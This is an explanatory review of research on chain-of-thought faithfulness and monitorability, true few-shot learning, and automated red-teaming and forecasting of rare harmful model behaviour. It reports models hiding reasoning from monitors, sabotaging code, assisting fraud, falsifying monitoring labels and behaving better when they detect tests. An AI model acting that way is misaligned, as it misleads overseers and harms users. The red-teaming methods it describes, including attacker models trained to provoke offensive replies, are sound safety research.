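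| | Examples only, no reasoning | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one text | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake (%) | – | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion (points) | 16.6 | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Factored decomposition did best on all three tests of faithfulness, but its accuracy was 4.2 points lower than that of chain of thought. This erased two-thirds of chain of thought's gain over answering without reasoning. Some of the loss came from sub-questions that made no sense on their own, which the model sometimes repeated without fixing. Keeping everything in one text preserved the accuracy but made the model more vulnerable to the user's suggestion than ordinary chain of thought did. A further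 test, in which the correct option in every worked example was "A", showed no clear difference between the methods.

The result on suggestions is the easiest to explain. A model that sees only "When was the band Paramore formed?" can't be swayed by a user's opinion about the original question. This removes the source of bias from most of the work, whether or not the model has become more candid. The steps that write the sub-questions and choose the final answer still see the suggestion, which would explain the remaining loss of 9.2 points. The test with inserted mistakes is harder to interpret, because a model that noticed the mistake and corrected it in later steps would keep its answer, and the test would count that as ignoring the reasoning. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one model and that better tools might change their conclusions.

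### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Developers have trained later models specifically to reason at length before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that Perez co-authored, considers whether developers could catch misbehaviour by reading this reasoning. It accepts that written reasoning is an incomplete record but argues that it can still be useful. For each token, a Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models, passes information through a fixed number of layers in one direction. To carry a result from a late layer back to an early one, it has to write something down and read it again. A task with enough consecutive steps therefore requires the model to write out some of its reasoning.

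This argument covers only hard tasks, and even on those a model might write down the harmless part of its reasoning and hide the rest. Korbak and colleagues also expected fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models improved. They point out that the usual tests of faithfulness use simple questions and don't distinguish reasoning a model needs to write from reasoning it only tends to write. That criticism also applies to the 2023 decomposition study.

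Many newer experiments build on the test with a suggested answer. Researchers add a hint to a question, select cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the reasoning of openly available models with their final answers and reports that the two differ in faithfulness. Monitoring only the answer could therefore miss something that the reasoning reveals.

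Researchers disagree about what it means when the reasoning leaves out the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a position paper from Oxford, argues that written reasoning shouldn't count as an explanation without further checks, such as experiments on the model's internal workings. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, from the evaluation group METR, treats the text as a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan, and argues that most safety work doesn't need complete faithfulness.

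*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) supports the practical view with a different test, which measured whether a model's explanations helped other models predict what it would do on related questions. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points for every model in the main comparison, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The same conclusion held for chain of thought. An explanation can pass this test and still omit an important influence, so the result is compatible with models failing to mention hints.

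Models also take illogical shortcuts in their reasoning without saying so. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a test in which models reviewed their own work in a separate conversation, and suggests that the strongest ones can recognise when their reasoning is illogical. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 of its confirmed shortcuts. But it also flagged 40 of the other questions, out of 69 in total, so the 13 correct flags are weak evidence that it recognised the real errors.

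Factored decomposition was meant to make reasoning more faithful by changing how a model answers. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, changed the model itself, using extra training to increase the mutual information between its reasoning and its output, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. In three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less informative, this training restored most or all of what a monitor could learn from the text. It also helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour in models that hadn't been altered this way. High mutual information doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is complete, but these results suggest that developers can make reasoning more informative after the main training.

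## Judging a model from a few examples, and later tests written by models

By 2021, few-shot learning was a main attraction of large language models. A user could put a few worked examples of a new task into the prompt, and a model such as GPT-3 would often do the task correctly on new cases without further training. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argued that these results had relied on many more examples than the papers reporting them counted.

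The wording of a prompt can change a model's accuracy a lot, and sometimes even a single comma makes a difference. Researchers therefore tried several wordings on a large held-out set of labelled examples and used the one that did best. The developers of GPT-3 chose prompts this way. The developers of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, tuned their prompts and label names on the 1.28 million images in ImageNet's training set and reported a 5% gain in accuracy from the prompts alone. Choosing prompts this way isn't possible with only five examples, and anyone who has thousands may do better to train a model on them.

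Perez and colleagues distinguish three kinds of few-shot learning that earlier papers had compared as if they were the same. In multi-distribution few-shot learning, developers have a few examples of the task and can choose a method using plenty of data from other tasks. In tuned few-shot learning, the model learns from a few examples, but its developers choose the prompt and other settings using a large labelled set from the same task. In true few-shot learning, developers must base every choice on the few examples alone. If a tuned method learns from 32 examples and its developers use 5,000 more to pick the prompt, Perez and colleagues would compare it with ordinary training on all 5,032.

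### Choosing a prompt with five examples

Their main test used LAMA, a collection of facts that a model has to complete. It covers 41 kinds of fact, such as where people were born. Perez and colleagues had an average of 12 prompts for each kind, and at most 16. One prompt is "The birthplace of Dante was _", which the model should complete with "Florence". Some prompts were hand-written, some were paraphrases, and some were phrases found in Wikipedia.

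They chose among the prompts with cross-validation, which estimates performance by holding out each part of the data in turn and learning from the rest. With five known birthplaces, a program writes four of them out as complete sentences, leaves the fifth unfinished, and records the probability that the model gives to the right city. The order of the examples also affects what a model predicts, so the program averages over all $5! = 120$ orders. Each example comes last in 24 of them. The score for a prompt $a$ is

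$$\text{CV}(a) = \frac{1}{120}\sum_{\pi} -\log p_a\big(y_{\pi(5)} \mid x_{\pi(5)},\ \text{the four examples before it}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is an order, $x$ is the person and $y$ is the birthplace. The program picks the prompt with the lowest score. Counting right answers would be simpler, but with five examples many prompts would tie. Minimum description length, which Perez and colleagues had already used to measure the value of sub-questions, gave similar results.

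Perez and his colleagues tested nine models, ranging from 82 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). On average, the selected prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt, and they closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. For the largest version of GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. A small model with the best prompt often beat a larger one whose prompt was chosen using five examples.

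Some of the gap may be luck, because Perez and colleagues seem to have used the same 120 test questions for each kind of fact both to identify the best prompt and to score it. The best of a dozen prompts will often have been lucky on those questions. The comparison with the average prompt doesn't have this problem, and its results were still discouraging. For most of the models, cross-validation beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time and had a 27% chance of lowering accuracy by about 13%. With the largest GPT-3, it chose a prompt that was 40% worse than average one time in twenty.

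None of the obvious remedies helped. Perez and colleagues tried up to 40 examples on the models small enough to make this practical, and saw no consistent improvement. More computation made no difference beyond a certain point. For the largest model, they also tried penalising prompts whose scores varied a lot, which raised the chance of choosing a better-than-average prompt from 50% to 51%. Results were similar on three other language tasks, which had only three or four prompts each.

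Settings other than the prompt were just as hard to choose. ADAPET, then the top few-shot method on SuperGLUE, a standard set of eight language tasks, fine-tunes a model on 32 examples of a task. Perez and colleagues considered 16 combinations of two settings, which control when training stops and what share of the words the model must fill in. The table gives the average scores.

| How the settings were chosen | SuperGLUE score |
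|---|---|
| Worst combination | 69.4 |
| Cross-validation | 73.0 |
| Minimum description length | 73.4 |
| Average combination | 73.9 |
| Best combination, using many labelled examples | 77.2 |

Cross-validation did no better than the average combination of settings, though it wasn't clearly worse, since their scores differed by less than the variation between training sets. A preliminary analysis suggested that choosing better-than-average settings would take several thousand examples.

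ADAPET's published score was 77.3, higher than those of two earlier methods, PET (74.1) and iPET (76.8). With settings chosen by cross-validation, it scored lower than both. The comparison is a little unfair to ADAPET, because Perez and colleagues used the published scores for PET and iPET, though they doubted that those methods had been designed without extra labelled data.

### The reply from PET's developers

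Schick and Schütze (2021) defended their method, PET, in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*. Their main answer was that users don't need to find the best prompt. A PET user writes several prompts, each turning a text into a fill-in-the-blank question. PET fine-tunes a separate model with each prompt. The models together label a pool of unlabelled texts, and a final classifier learns from those labels.

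They tried this on three datasets with 23 prompts each and either 10 or 100 labelled examples. PET beat even the best single prompt. Four prompts gave almost the same results as all 23, and adding nonsense prompts hardly changed the results, even when they outnumbered the good ones. When no unlabelled texts were available, texts written by GPT-2 usually worked about as well.

Schick and Schütze then tested PET on RAFT, a benchmark of 11 practical tasks such as spotting complaints on Twitter and sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types. Each task has 50 labelled examples, and the test answers are private, so nobody can tune a prompt on them. PET averaged 69.6, compared with 62.7 for GPT-3 and 73.5 for people without special expertise. It came close to the human score on seven tasks, though one of these results means little because people scored lower than they would have by always giving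 the most common answer. PET did badly on hate speech, scoring 48.3 against 72.2 for people. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) later reported that another fine-tuning method, T-Few, reached 75.8% with RAFT's standard prompts, the first result above the human baseline.

This is good evidence that a method can work well without tuning on the target task. It doesn't show that cross-validation can pick a prompt, since PET doesn't require picking one. PET also used data that true few-shot learning rules out. Schick and Schütze chose question-style prompts and default training settings after testing on other datasets with plenty of labels, which Perez and colleagues would count as multi-distribution learning. For RAFT, the final classifier also trained on the unlabelled test texts, between 150 and 5,000 per task.

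The two papers partly agree, because the 2021 paper had also recommended using unlabelled data or data from other tasks. They also agree that reliability is a problem. Schick and Schütze call it a "major obstacle" that users can't know in advance how well PET will do on their task.

### Do prompts still matter this much?

The 2021 paper predicted that choosing prompts would become less reliable as models grew. Later evidence on size is mixed. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes one study of 11 classification tasks in which larger models were less affected by small changes to the prompt. It also describes a study in which strong, openly available models still did much worse on the least favourable of several equivalent prompts, and users can't easily guess which prompt that will be.

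Researchers continue to report large effects from prompt wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, whose worst prompt scored 9.38%. It also cites an evaluation of 20 models on 39 tasks in which rewording the instructions changed which models scored best. This is a problem for anyone comparing models, even with thousands of test questions. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) examined 12,000 instructions, each in 11 styles, and also treats small changes of wording as a threat to reliability.

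Many of the figures come from older models. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the robustness studies in the healthcare paper include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. These figures are evidence that the problem outlasted GPT-3, but they don't measure how large it is in the strongest models of late 2026.

In his thesis, Perez blames prompt sensitivity on next-word prediction, which rewards attention to small details of formatting. He concludes that few-shot learning isn't useful for most real applications, where people need to ensure a minimum level of performance.

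The explanation is plausible, but the 2021 experiments don't test it, because they don't compare models trained on different objectives. It also explains only why prompts matter, not why five examples are too few to choose one. ADAPET shows that these are separate problems, since choosing its settings was just as hard even though its prompt was fixed and its model had trained on labelled examples of the task. The difficulty of choosing looks like an ordinary statistical problem. In 2021 Perez and colleagues suggested something similar for the largest models, whose more complex behaviour might take more examples to measure.

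If the training objective were the main cause, further training to follow instructions should help. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, models with such training still do worse when an instruction uses valid but unfamiliar wording. Changing the objective afterwards therefore hasn't been enough, though this doesn't refute Perez, since the extra training may leave old habits in place. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) describes the mechanism as still poorly understood.

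Perez's practical conclusion is too strong, because few-shot methods gave useful results on RAFT with 50 examples per task. His objection still holds in that these methods had no way to guarantee the result for a new task.

### Using one model to test another

The last paper in the thesis, which Perez wrote with researchers at DeepMind, instead uses a model to write hundreds of thousands of test cases.

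Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, wanted to find a model's harmful replies before users did. People had usually written tests for this by hand, which is slow and limits the tests to faults they can imagine. In the automated method, one model writes questions, the model under test answers them, and a classifier flags the harmful answers.

The model under test was a chatbot based on DeepMind's Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. Gopher also wrote the questions, and a smaller version of it, trained on conversations that people had labelled, judged whether the replies were offensive. The simplest prompt asked for a list of questions to ask someone. It produced 500,000 different questions, of which 3.7%, or more than 18,000, drew an offensive reply. This prompt didn't have to be reliable in the way that the 2021 paper required, because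 a test writer can produce thousands of useless questions and still succeed if a few others expose a fault.

Perez and colleagues also trained the question-writing model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it each time it provoked an offensive reply. This raised the rate of offensive replies above 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible worked well. Judged by success rate alone, this was the best test, but it mostly found the same fault repeatedly. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model kept the questions more varied, making them about as difficult and diverse as questions written by paid human testers.

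The failures also suggested repairs. The chatbot kept repeating an offensive joke that appeared 546 times in its training data, so developers could remove the joke before training the next version. Of the 100 phrases most closely linked to offensive replies, 37 did not appear in the dataset human testers had produced.

The same approach also revealed other faults. In 1,709 replies, the chatbot repeated at least 13 consecutive words from its training data. When asked for a phone number, it sometimes gave real numbers as its own, including a hospital's. It spoke offensively about some groups of people much more often than about others. In longer conversations, one offensive reply made another more likely, which suggests that developers should stop such conversations early.

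Bulk testing provides plenty of examples, but its results depend on the classifier. If the classifier doesn't recognise a kind of harm, it will miss it even across half a million questions, and it can also flag harmless replies. The question-writing model also leaves out some kinds of question, and Perez and colleagues recommend using the method alongside human testers. They also warn that outsiders could use the method to attack commercial systems, though developers can run more tests than outsiders, see the training data and fix faults before release.

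Perez and others at Anthropic broadened the approach in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), in which language models wrote the tests used to study model behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, evaluations took much less effort to make this way. The team ran more than 150 of them and found behaviours new to researchers.

### From finding failures to forecasting them

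A popular model may answer billions of queries a day, far more than even a very large test includes. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, including Perez, tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. Their method is based on a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If this were 1 in 10,000 for every query, a test with 1,000 queries would have about a 10% chance of catching the behaviour, but the behaviour would almost certainly occur among 100,000 queries in real use.

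Real queries vary, and much of the risk comes from the few most dangerous ones. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and look at the highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare maxima, suggests that these follow a simple pattern:

$$Q_\psi(n) \approx c + d\log n$$

Here $Q_\psi(n)$ is the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds. The program estimates $c$ and $d$ from the ten highest scores and extends the line to larger $n$. A test with 1,000 queries can then give a forecast for 100,000, even if every sampled reply in the test was harmless.

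To check this, a version of Claude used the 2022 red-teaming strategy to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues forecast the most dangerous query in a large group from a much smaller one. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been very far off. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

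The forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source. That is a big assumption for misuse, since attackers change their approach when something fails. But a developer gets a warning about a failure that hasn't happened yet, which an ordinary test can't provide.

In mid-2025 Perez also posted *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, about cases where models do worse when given more computation for reasoning, and *Agentic Misalignment*, about models as possible insider threats. Anthropic returned to insider threats in July 2026 with four case studies, in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels for monitoring AI and coached whistleblowers.

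Other researchers have made model-written testing more systematic. *SpecEval* (2025) uses models to write test prompts from the behaviour rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and to judge whether the replies follow those rules. In some of its examples GPT-4.1 did both, so any misreading of a rule could affect both steps. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models from nine providers. Its scenarios came partly from people and partly from two Anthropic tools: Bloom, which generates tests for a chosen trait, and Petri, which uses AI agents to probe a model over a whole conversation.

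A model may detect that these tools are testing it and behave better than usual, a problem that hardly arose with the chatbot of 2022. Writing more tests doesn't solve this if they all look artificial. Anthropic added countermeasures to Petri in January 2026, and by March its researchers were measuring how easily Petri's conversations could be told apart from real ones.
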